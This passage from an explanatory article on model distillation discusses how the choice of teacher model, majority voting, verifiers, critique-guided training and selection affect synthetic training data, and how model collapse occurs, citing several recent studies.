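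The first gain can be large. In the earlier example, a teacher with a 2% pass rate made four attempts at each of 300 hard problems and produced about 24 correct answers, covering 23 problems. A teacher with a 50% pass rate would produce about 600 correct answers, covering 281 problems. The second gain is less dependable, and some students do worse with a stronger teacher.

### What the capacity gap studies left out

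In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Yuetai Li and colleagues reported that the capacity gap, where a stronger teacher produces a weaker student, occurs when students train on reasoning traces. They compared large teachers with small ones, and teachers that write long traces with those that write short ones.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, point out that those comparisons used only problems that both teachers had solved. That is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reasoning, but it excludes the problems that only the stronger teacher solved, which a developer choosing a teacher would keep.

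The earlier study also didn't compare the students' scores with their own scores before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison on five maths tests and found that most students got worse whichever teacher they had, so the original experiment had mostly measured which teacher lowered scores less.

For a fairer test, they chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The teachers' average score on these tasks was more than 30 percentage points above the students', so the students had something to learn. Most tasks had 150 training problems and 100 test problems. Each teacher contributed every training problem it solved. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

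They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. They looked for this only on tasks where training consistently helped:

| Teachers compared | Tasks tested | Training consistently helped | Capacity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (short traces) and QwQ-32B-Preview (long traces) | 15 | 10 | 2 |
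| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, the three tasks without a capacity gap were working out dates, completing sequences of brackets, and tracking seven objects as people swap them. In the second row, the only two tasks with a capacity gap were tracking the seven objects and using someone's schedule to work out when an event happened.

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap "does not consistently dominate". That is fair for the table as a whole, but eight out of 11 is most of the tasks in the first comparison. The average scores give a better idea of how much it matters. These cover all 15 tasks, including those where training didn't reliably help:

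| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 48.7% |
| 1.5B | 67.2% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| 3B | 74.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| 7B | 78.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The smallest student scored 4.5 points lower when it learned from the 72B teacher instead of the 14B one, while the others scored about 2 points higher. Long traces were slightly better at every size. So the capacity gap appeared with a very small student and a much larger teacher, and elsewhere the choice made little difference on average.

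Most of these results come from single training runs, and with 100 test questions, a difference of several points on one task can easily be luck. The team repeated four of the tasks three times and reached the same conclusions about them.

### More examples or better ones?

The choice of teacher mattered most where the teachers' scores differed widely. In the bracket task, where the model has to supply the missing closing brackets, the 72B teacher scored 61% and the 14B teacher 32%. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems, and the 14B teacher solved 49. The 1.5B student scored 49% when trained on the 72B teacher's examples and 14% when trained on the 14B teacher's.

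Kajitsuka and colleagues then restored the filter, which left only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved. The 1.5B student now scored 12% with either teacher. Across the four student sizes, the average difference between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. The pattern was the same, but smaller, for sorting words alphabetically, the other task with a wide difference between teachers.

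The filter changed which teacher's students scored higher on average. Without it, the 72B teacher's students averaged 68.0% across the 15 tasks and the 14B teacher's averaged 67.5%. With it, the 72B teacher's students fell to 64.3% and the 14B teacher's to 65.7%. The filter had removed 12.7% of the 72B teacher's examples and 4.8% of the 14B teacher's.

The filtered comparison also tests the second gain, better reasoning in each example, because both teachers' examples covered the same problems and had correct answers. If the stronger teacher's reasoning were better to learn from, its students should have stayed ahead. The 72B teacher's students fell 1.4 points behind, and the long-trace teacher's students were 1.2 points ahead of the short-trace teacher's. Better reasoning in each example therefore helped very little on these tasks.

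The team attributes the stronger teachers' advantage mainly to the quantity of data. That is probably right, but the experiment can't quite show it, because the filter made the dataset both smaller and easier. It removed 46 of the 72B teacher's 90 bracket examples, all of them problems that the 14B teacher had failed. Removing 46 examples at random instead would show how much quantity matters by itself. Coverage of hard problems may be part of the benefit, as in the work on DART-Math.

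Which teacher is stronger also depends on the task. QwQ is built for long reasoning, but on the bracket task it scored only 40%, compared with 59% for the short-trace model, and its students did worse too.

### Proofs about Rust programs

The differences between teachers can be much larger on harder tasks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to write proofs that Rust programs meet their specifications. A tool called Verus checks each proof.

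The student, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, first trained on 6.9 million programs with verified proofs. It then trained on 4,557 examples from the logs of an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent wrote a proof, read the errors from Verus and revised the proof until it passed.

On 560 tasks from real software systems, the student found a valid proof within 100 attempts for 39%. When trained on logs from o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, it found one for 15%. With extra rounds to fix failed proofs, the figures rose to 49% and 22%.

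A student that had seen no agent logs also solved 15%, or 20% with the extra rounds. So the logs from o4-mini added almost nothing, even though the pipeline kept only attempts that ended in a valid proof.

Part of the difference is probably the number of successful logs. Within 100 attempts, Sonnet could prove 46% of the benchmark tasks and o4-mini 15%, so o4-mini probably supplied fewer, especially on hard tasks. The content of the logs may matter too. The team tried several models as teachers and found Sonnet's logs particularly informative about its reasoning and actions. A student has less to learn from a log that shows little of how the teacher solved the task.

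Training on the stronger teacher's data made the student worse on a separate set of small algorithmic programs. It solved 57% on its first attempt before training on Sonnet's logs and 18% afterwards. With 100 attempts, it solved 79% before and 75% afterwards, so it had mostly become less reliable at tasks it could still do.

### Web agents and a newer teacher that did worse

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained small models to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's administration pages. They compared three of Google's Gemini models as teachers. Each teacher attempted 3,000 synthetic tasks on six sites, and a Gemini judge decided which attempts succeeded. They trained the student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the successful attempts and then tested it on WebArena, a benchmark of human-written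 tasks on the same kinds of site.

| Teacher | Success on the synthetic tasks | Teacher's own WebArena score | Student's WebArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 51.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 53.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | – | 24.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than Gemini 3 Pro and scores higher on WebArena, but its student did 9 points worse. A developer who chose between them by benchmark score would have chosen the worse teacher. Ranking the teachers by their success on the synthetic tasks gave the same order as ranking them by their students' performance, although three teachers are too few to establish a rule.

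The amount of data explains less here than it did for the bracket task. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on about 1,740 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 2,322. In a separate experiment with a newer student, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's trajectories from 2,322 to 1,430 lowered the WebArena score by only 1.3 points. Unless the older student needed far more data than the newer one, most of the 9-point difference must come from which tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved and how it solved them.

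The judge may be one reason, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks and judged every model's attempts, including its own. Lù and Reddy haven't measured how often it accepts a failed attempt, so the three datasets may contain different shares of failures. But the students' scores don't depend on this judge, because WebArena has its own checks.

### Better solvers that taught worse

For OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues had three teachers answer mathematics and code questions. They kept 31,600 unchecked answers from each teacher, so the number of examples could not affect the comparison, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each set.

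The best teacher was QwQ-32B. Its student's average score on eight tests in maths, code and science was 1.9 points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1's student after training on code questions, and 2.6 points higher after training on maths questions. But DeepSeek-R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on many of these tests, including by 9 points on CodeElo, a coding test, and by 23 on JEEBench, which has questions from an Indian entrance exam.

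QwQ's advantage didn't hold on every test. After training on maths questions, its student led by 6.8 points on the maths tests but trailed by 4 on the coding tests. The third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was far behind both. After training on code questions, its student averaged 29.0%, compared with 44.2% for QwQ's, and solved almost none of the coding problems. The choice of teacher therefore still matters, but ranking teachers by test scores can put the best ones in the wrong order.

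*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broader comparison called AgoraBench. Six models each wrote 10,000 training examples in nine settings. The settings combined three subjects (maths, code and following instructions) with three jobs (writing new problems with answers, answering existing problems, and improving existing examples). Llama-3.1-8B trained on each unfiltered set.

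The score is again the share of a performance gap that the student closes. Here, the gap is between Llama-3.1-8B without this training and the version Meta trained to follow instructions.

| Teacher | Average score on benchmarks | Average share of the gap its students closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 11.3% |
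| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 15.9% |

Kim and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model solves problems and how useful its training data is. In writing new coding problems, data from Llama-3.1-8B closed 55.7% of the gap, compared with 23.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.6% for the largest Llama. GPT-4o was best at writing new problems, while Claude was best at improving existing examples.

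But the averages are weak evidence that solving and teaching ability are unrelated. The two best solvers were also the two best teachers, and the correlation between average solving and teaching scores is about 0.5, though six models are too few to rule out chance. The 54 individual results are stronger evidence, because solving ability explained less than a tenth of their variation. All six models date from 2024, and there was only one student model.

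A stronger teacher can also make a student worse when the student learns from token probabilities instead of text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted formulas that predict a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and the quality of its teacher. Improving the teacher lowers the student's loss up to a point, then raises it. They attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their size.

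The sharpest losses come from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* Their student, Qwen3-8B, had already trained extensively on reasoning. The teacher was the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote answers to 80,000 requests for programming solutions. They also tried several ways of sharing the writing between teacher and student. These are the scores on four coding tests, three of them versions of LiveCodeBench:

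| Training data | Version 5 | Version 6 | Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.1% | 49.6% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Teacher writes everything | 41.3% | 36.6% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Student reasons, teacher writes the final answer | 35.3% | 33.1% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Student writes everything after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5% | 43.4% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Teacher and student alternate (TESSY) | 62.9% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

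The teacher's own solutions made the student worse on all four tests and cut its OJBench score by more than half. The same data slightly improved a larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, which hadn't had the reasoning training, but left it well below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. A student with little skill at a task can gain from data that would harm a more skilled one.

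### Why a student may learn less

Huang and colleagues blame the losses mainly on text that is unfamiliar to the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 use different phrases to connect their reasoning steps. GPT-OSS might begin with "We need to solve a problem", and Qwen3 with "Okay, let's see". Training on GPT-OSS's text therefore also pushes the student to change its style, which may disrupt reasoning that already worked.

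The TESSY method tries to avoid this drawback by having the student write the connecting phrases and the teacher write the substance, such as formulas and ideas for an algorithm. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where it switches between connecting phrases and substance. Nearly 78% of the tokens still come from the teacher, but the student improved on all four tests.

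The differences between teachers also fit this explanation. Alternating beat the teacher's own text by 16.8 points with GPT-OSS, by 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1, and by 1.1 with a large Qwen3 model, whose style should be closest to the student's. Familiarity could also help explain why QwQ taught a Qwen student better than DeepSeek-R1 did, though Guha and colleagues didn't test that.

Still, style alone doesn't explain all the results in the table. When the student wrote everything after seeing the teacher's answer, its scores also fell. When the teacher wrote only the final answer, the student did worse on all three versions of LiveCodeBench than when the teacher wrote everything. Length may also matter, because a student that copies a long-winded teacher may reach the token limit before it gets to an answer. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, TESSY's combined answers were correct on 11% more of OJBench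 than GPT-OSS's own answers, and GPT-OSS caught up only at 64,000.

Another explanation is that some of the teacher's steps are too hard for the student to learn. For the earlier equation (1 + d)² = 1 + 4d, where d isn't zero, a strong teacher may write "so d = 2" straight away. A weaker one may expand the left side to 1 + 2d + d², cancel the 1s, reach d² = 2d and divide by d. A small student can learn each of those steps, but from the short version it may learn only to state an answer at that point. The 0.5B student's losses with the 72B teacher fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Kajitsuka and colleagues didn't examine which steps the students failed to learn.

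Forgetting is the third candidate. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the student's earlier skills, and a well-trained student has more of them to lose. On a set of maths problems, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students lost less when training updated their weights fewer times.

This also undermined a proposed fix for the capacity gap. Yuetai Li and colleagues had mixed traces from a stronger and a weaker teacher, which seemed to work better than using the stronger teacher's traces alone. But they had processed the mixture in batches of 20 examples and the unmixed data in batches of two, so the student made a tenth as many updates with the mixture. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used batches of 20 for both, the stronger teacher's traces did as well as the mixture or better.

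Forgetting may have contributed to the coding losses as well. Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes over the data so that the rival methods would not be undertrained. That is a lot for a model that could already do the task, and in the earlier experiments on teacher hacking, problems appeared when students went over a fixed dataset many times. Forgetting may also explain the drop in first-attempt success after training on Sonnet's proof logs.

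These explanations overlap, and no experiment here separates them cleanly. Unfamiliar text causes larger updates, for example, and larger updates can cause more forgetting.

### How to choose between teachers

Because benchmark scores can mislead, several of these studies offer other measures. The easiest is to check whether the students have anything to learn from the teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest giving the candidate teachers and students a few worked examples in the prompt and comparing their average scores. In their tests, training usually helped when the teachers were more than 30 points ahead. Training was unreliable on three tasks where the difference was between 20 and 30 points. On object counting, the 7B student's score fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

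If there is room to improve, the developer can run each teacher on a sample of the training problems and count the accepted answers. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the stronger teacher had a clear advantage when it supplied at least 1.3 times as many examples as the weaker one. That figure comes from only two tasks, so it is a rough guide. The web-agent results also support measuring success on the training tasks, because a developer who did so would have rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro.

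The number of accepted answers doesn't measure how easy they are to learn from, so Kim and colleagues measured properties of the data itself: the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the problems, the variety of both, and how surprising the answers were to the student. Combined with each teacher's solving ability, these measures explained about a third of the variation in how much students improved (R² = 0.325), which is more than solving ability explained alone. The team fitted the weight of each measure to the same 54 results it was trying to explain, so the method would probably do worse with new teachers.

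A low training loss is not a good sign either. In Lù and Reddy's experiments, students trained on Gemini 3 Flash's trajectories reached a lower loss than students trained on Gemini 3 Pro's, but did much worse on WebArena. Simple or repetitive text is easy to predict, so a student can predict it well without learning much.

The most direct way to choose a teacher is to run a trial. Before building their full set of 1.2 million examples, Guha and colleagues chose QwQ by training on 31,600 examples from each teacher, less than 3% of the final number. The trial should include the student's score before this training, because otherwise a developer might pick the better of two teachers when both make the student worse.

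### What a stronger teacher cannot fix

A stronger teacher still fails on some problems, and those go missing from the data in the same way. The Rust team took 2,000 programs that already had valid proofs, removed the proofs and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one try at proving each program. It succeeded on 871, and the other 1,129 gave the student no reasoning to learn from.

A better teacher also doesn't increase the student's capacity. The 0.5B student scored 11% on the bracket task after training on the 72B teacher's examples, while the teacher scored 61%. Training on Gemini 3 Pro's trajectories raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's WebArena score from 31.0% to 41.5%, but a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family improved only from 3.1% to 9.2%. When the student is that small, switching to a larger one would probably help more than using a better teacher.

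A higher pass rate also doesn't show that the remaining errors are random. If they are rarer but still follow a pattern, the student can learn them, and the developer is less likely to notice. If 2% of examples contain mistakes, a random check of 50 would find none 36% of the time.

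## How can the same teacher be made to write better data?

A developer who can't get a stronger teacher can often get better data from the one they have without changing its weights. They can split the task, take a vote among the teacher's answers, use a verifier to pick out the good ones, have the teacher criticise a faulty solution instead of continuing it, or include the correct answer or useful documents in the prompt. Voting is the simplest because it needs only more attempts, but that also means it adds no information that the teacher lacks.

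### Voting among the teacher's answers

A developer can remove a teacher's random errors by voting, which means collecting several attempts at each question and keeping the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher picks the right one in 60% of its attempts. The most common answer is right about 79% of the time with 15 attempts and about 98% of the time with 101. But if the teacher picks the right answer in only 40% of attempts, voting reinforces its systematic error and makes the data worse. The most common answer is then right about 21% of the time with 15 attempts and 2% with 101.

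Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for two answers. If ρ is the chance that one attempt is right and m is the number of attempts, the chance that the vote misses the teacher's usual answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but m has no effect on whether the usual answer is right. We can't detect a wrong usual answer from the vote counts either, because a teacher produces the same lopsided count whether it is consistently wrong or consistently right.

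The damage can grow when a model trains on its own votes. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a question with no known answer many times, votes by taking the most common answer, and is rewarded for each attempt that matches it. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by more. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call such answers "false-popular" and find that the share of questions where the most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

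Checking calculations with code can correct a vote in which most of the teacher's attempts are wrong. A model turns the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the attempt's answer. Attempts that pass this check get extra votes. Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. If three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones pass, and each passing attempt counts as five votes instead of one, the right answer wins by 16 votes to 10.

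| Model and test | Before training | Plain votes | Votes weighted by checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 50.4% | 88.4% | 89.5% |

The models trained on the test questions without the answers. Most of the gains from checking are small compared with the variation between runs, but checking helped in all 15 combinations of model and test. For the first model, it added 0.2 points on the easiest MATH problems and 2 on the hardest. The large gains from plain voting need some caution because a score of zero is implausibly low for Qwen3-4B. Part of its improvement probably came from learning to finish within the 2,560-token limit.

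A developer can also ignore weak majorities. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a common training algorithm makes them especially harmful. It scales the reward by how rare success is within a group of attempts, so each attempt that agrees with the winner gets a weight of

√((1 − f)/f)

where f is the winner's share of the attempts. The weight is 1 if the winner has half the attempts and 3 if it has a tenth, so the least certain winners have the strongest effect per attempt.

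Their method rewards the winning answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, training only discourages answers that are both rare and written with unusual uncertainty. With 32 attempts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on the 2025 AIME with this method, compared with 16.8% with plain voting. A smaller Qwen model gained 5.8 points on the same test but lost 2.1 on another. The thresholds help when wrong answers are scattered, but a wrong answer that clearly wins the vote is still rewarded.

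Majority voting can also correct wrong answers in an answer key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, replaced a given answer with the model's majority answer if the same answer kept winning and its share was rising. This raised the average score on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9% when half of the 800 given answers had been replaced with text the model would almost never write. They think wrong answers are more harmful when the model does sometimes write them, because training can then reward them, as with Whisper's wrong words. The corrections helped there too, by 3.9 points on average. But the supporting theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key, so it doesn't cover the worst systematic errors.

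### How good does a verifier have to be?

A verifier can bring in information that the votes lack, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it must be in a simple case. The teacher labels inputs with one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The kept data then contain right and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so the right ones are in the majority if p is below

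p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the student is always right if p is below p\* and always wrong if p is above it. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is 50%, as in a vote between two answers.

For a rough idea of what this means in practice, the formula can be applied to two error rates that *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, collects for maths:

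| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Highest tolerable teacher error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 71% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths | 60.8% | 2.0% | 97% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

AceMath rejects two in five correct answers but is still a much better filter if the developer can generate the extra attempts. Even so, on the hard problems in the earlier example, where the pass rate is 2%, it would keep more wrong answers than right ones. The theorem covers only two classes, and maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so the real thresholds may be less strict.

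With limited data, the change from failure to success is gradual. In simulations with a weak verifier, students trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than those trained on more, because the extra data also strengthened the verifier's mistakes.

Feng and colleagues then tried a harder task, predicting the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They trained a small model on 200,000 correct examples and counted predictions within 1% as right. Its first choice was right 20.2% of the time. When it listed its 50 most promising answers, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time. The model could often write a correct answer without being able to pick it out.

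The team next used this model as a teacher. A student trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the teacher, even though it had 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also weakened the verifier by letting through some of the wrong answers at random. The student overtook the teacher once p\* reached about 0.65, where the verifier still accepts about half of all wrong answers.

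Their last experiment used a Llama 2 model as the teacher to write news summaries. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. An eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen this way, trained a better student than the full set of human summaries did. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability worked only about as well as selecting at random. Llama 2's own selections worked better. So a better writer isn't always a better verifier, at least by this method, which may mainly pick out summaries that are easy to learn rather than accurate ones.

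### Programs and model judges

A compiler, a unit test or a proof checker applies the same rules to every answer, whichever model wrote it. That makes programs the safest verifiers when available, though they check only what has been specified. Code can pass weak tests and still be wrong, and a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. If a model writes the checking program, as in the work on weighted votes, that model may also misread the question in the same way as the teacher.

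A model judge is more likely to share the teacher's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The models judged their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. The study measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

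Suppose a teacher is right 40% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 27 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, only half of the accepted answers are right, and the gain is 10 points.

Gains were largest when a model judged answers from another model family and smallest when it judged its own. Maths and logic benefited most from judging. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-judging may have helped little partly because many reasoning models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

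Lu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Llama 2's success at choosing its own summaries, but Lu and colleagues asked models for a reasoned verdict on each answer, while Feng and colleagues ranked summaries by probability. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-judging in older models. For a modern pipeline that uses a model as the judge, a judge from a different model family than the teacher is the better default.

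Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The analysis also found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

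Repeated checks also catch fewer errors when the judges make the same mistakes. If each of five independent judges accepts 30% of wrong answers, all five accept a given wrong answer only 0.24% of the time. If instead every judge accepts the same 30% and rejects the rest, that 30% remains however many such judges are added. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a verifier on the teacher's own errors. AceMath's low acceptance rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers, so the rate may be higher in a real pipeline.

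A stronger teacher's mistakes are harder to catch. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can easily spot, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through a well-organised solution. A developer who upgrades the teacher may need to upgrade the verifier too.

### Why judging can outlast solving

A model can often judge an answer that it couldn't have written. For example, it's hard to find the two prime factors of 8,633 in your head, but easy to check 89 and 97 by multiplying them. Similarly, a teacher can sometimes find a student's mistake in a problem it can't solve itself. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a teacher that has read part of a student's solution solves the problem, and how well it finds errors.

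The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the student had 1.7 billion. The researchers took 85 of the student's wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut each one at seven points, and had the teacher continue 16 times from each cut. Starting from scratch, the teacher was right 82% of the time. When it continued from about seven-eighths of the way through the student's solution, it was right 29% of the time. The teacher's continuations of correct solutions were right at least 93% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The teacher was following the student's mistakes, and it gave the student's wrong answer in 1% of its attempts at the start and 35% at the last cut.

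The researchers also asked the teacher to list the errors in the same partial solutions, without giving it the right answer. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real, and that share hardly depended on how well it could continue the solution. The difference is probably because a model tends to take the earlier steps as given when it continues a text, but examines them when asked to find errors. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Another model judged whether each listed error was real, and the percentages don't account for errors the teacher missed.

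This matters for on-policy distillation, because about a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher rarely reached the right answer. The proposed method, CriticOPD, makes the teacher a critic first:

1. The student attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The teacher sees the attempt and the reference answer, lists the errors and suggests a short fix for each.
3. The student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest with this critique in its prompt.
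4. The teacher scores the rewrite with the critique in view, and the student trains on it without the critique.

From three-quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher could reach the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 14% for the original text. The student's average across six maths tests rose from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7%, and a smaller student's rose from 34.8% to 38.9%.

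### Reference answers and sources

Giving the teacher the reference answer lets it criticise solutions to problems that it can't solve. However, the teacher can then more easily write reasoning that only appears to lead to the answer. In the earlier problem about choosing four courses, for example, a teacher that knows the answer is nine can adjust its cases until they add up to nine.

The CriticOPD experiments suggest that this risk is real. Removing the reference answer but keeping the critique lowered the student's average by 0.9 points, while removing the critique but keeping the answer lowered it by 5.9 points, to below ordinary on-policy distillation. Without the critique, the student probably jumped to the known answer without correcting its reasoning, and learned to do the same in training. These comparisons used one training run each, but the 5.9-point drop is too large for ordinary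 variation between runs to explain. Knowing the answer is therefore most useful for finding mistakes, and if the teacher uses it to write a solution, the steps need to be checked separately.

Source documents carry less of this risk because they supply facts for the reasoning but usually not its conclusion. In two experiments described earlier, they made the data more varied and reduced factual errors. They can also help a judge. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), a study of software bugs, the judge chose better from the same set of proposed fixes when it could also see information from the rest of the software project.

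### How much can selection recover from a weak model?

*Inference-time amplification* means getting better results from a model by using more computation when it answers, without changing its weights. Sunkaraneni and colleagues separate two requirements, that at least one attempt is right and that the system can identify it.

GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight fixes for each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Model critics removed fixes that looked faulty. Other model calls then compared the remaining fixes in pairs, and the fix that won the most comparisons became the answer. The selection never used the hidden tests that decide whether a fix works.

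A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 79.0%, the most any selector could reach. Selecting with critics and comparisons reached 76.4%, or 78% of the possible gain. On two sets of maths problems, selection recovered 85% and 77% of the possible gain, well ahead of a majority vote.

An unreliable judge can do this well because a majority vote can be more accurate than a single comparison. If the judge picks the right fix in 60% of comparisons, a majority vote over 15 independent comparisons picks it 79% of the time. The teacher's pass rate can be far lower than 60%, because the vote is now about which of two fixes is better, not what the fix should be. But the judge has to be better than chance on each kind of pair. If it usually prefers a certain kind of wrong fix, more comparisons make the result worse. In some of the experiments, a misaligned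 judge lowered performance.

A small improvement in the judge's accuracy can make selection much more effective. With a fixed set of proposals from a Qwen model, the extra project information raised the judge's accuracy on pairs only from about 54% to 59%, but it raised the share of the possible gain that selection recovered from 24% to 40%.

The gain from selecting the best attempt can be very large when many models contribute attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a perfect selector choosing from every system's attempts would have solved 98.9% of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of computer tasks. Ordinary model judges fall short of a perfect selector partly because they often give two complex solutions the same score.

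Sunkaraneni and colleagues showed how much better the answers in a dataset could be, but they didn't train a student on the selected answers, so their results don't show how much a student would learn from them. Selection also can't help with the 21% of bugs for which all eight fixes failed.

### When the student becomes the next teacher

If these methods produce a student better than its teacher, the developer can use that student to write the next dataset, and repeat. Without checks, this can lead to *model collapse*, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). As each generation learns from the previous one's output, rare content from the original data disappears first. Later, the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to that data.

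Chance alone can leave a rare topic out of the data. If each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of covering a topic and the teacher writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers it. A student that learns only from those documents can't pass the topic on. Models also add errors because they can't represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect.

Random errors that would average out in one round can become permanent over several. In the earlier straight-line example, a student that learns from a slope of 1.5 might end up with 1.47 because of noise in its data. If that student becomes the next teacher, its own student's estimates centre on 1.47, so the random error has become systematic.

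To test this in language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then wrote a dataset of the same size to replace the articles when training the next generation, and each later generation did the same. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles (lower is better), and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, later generations got only slightly worse.

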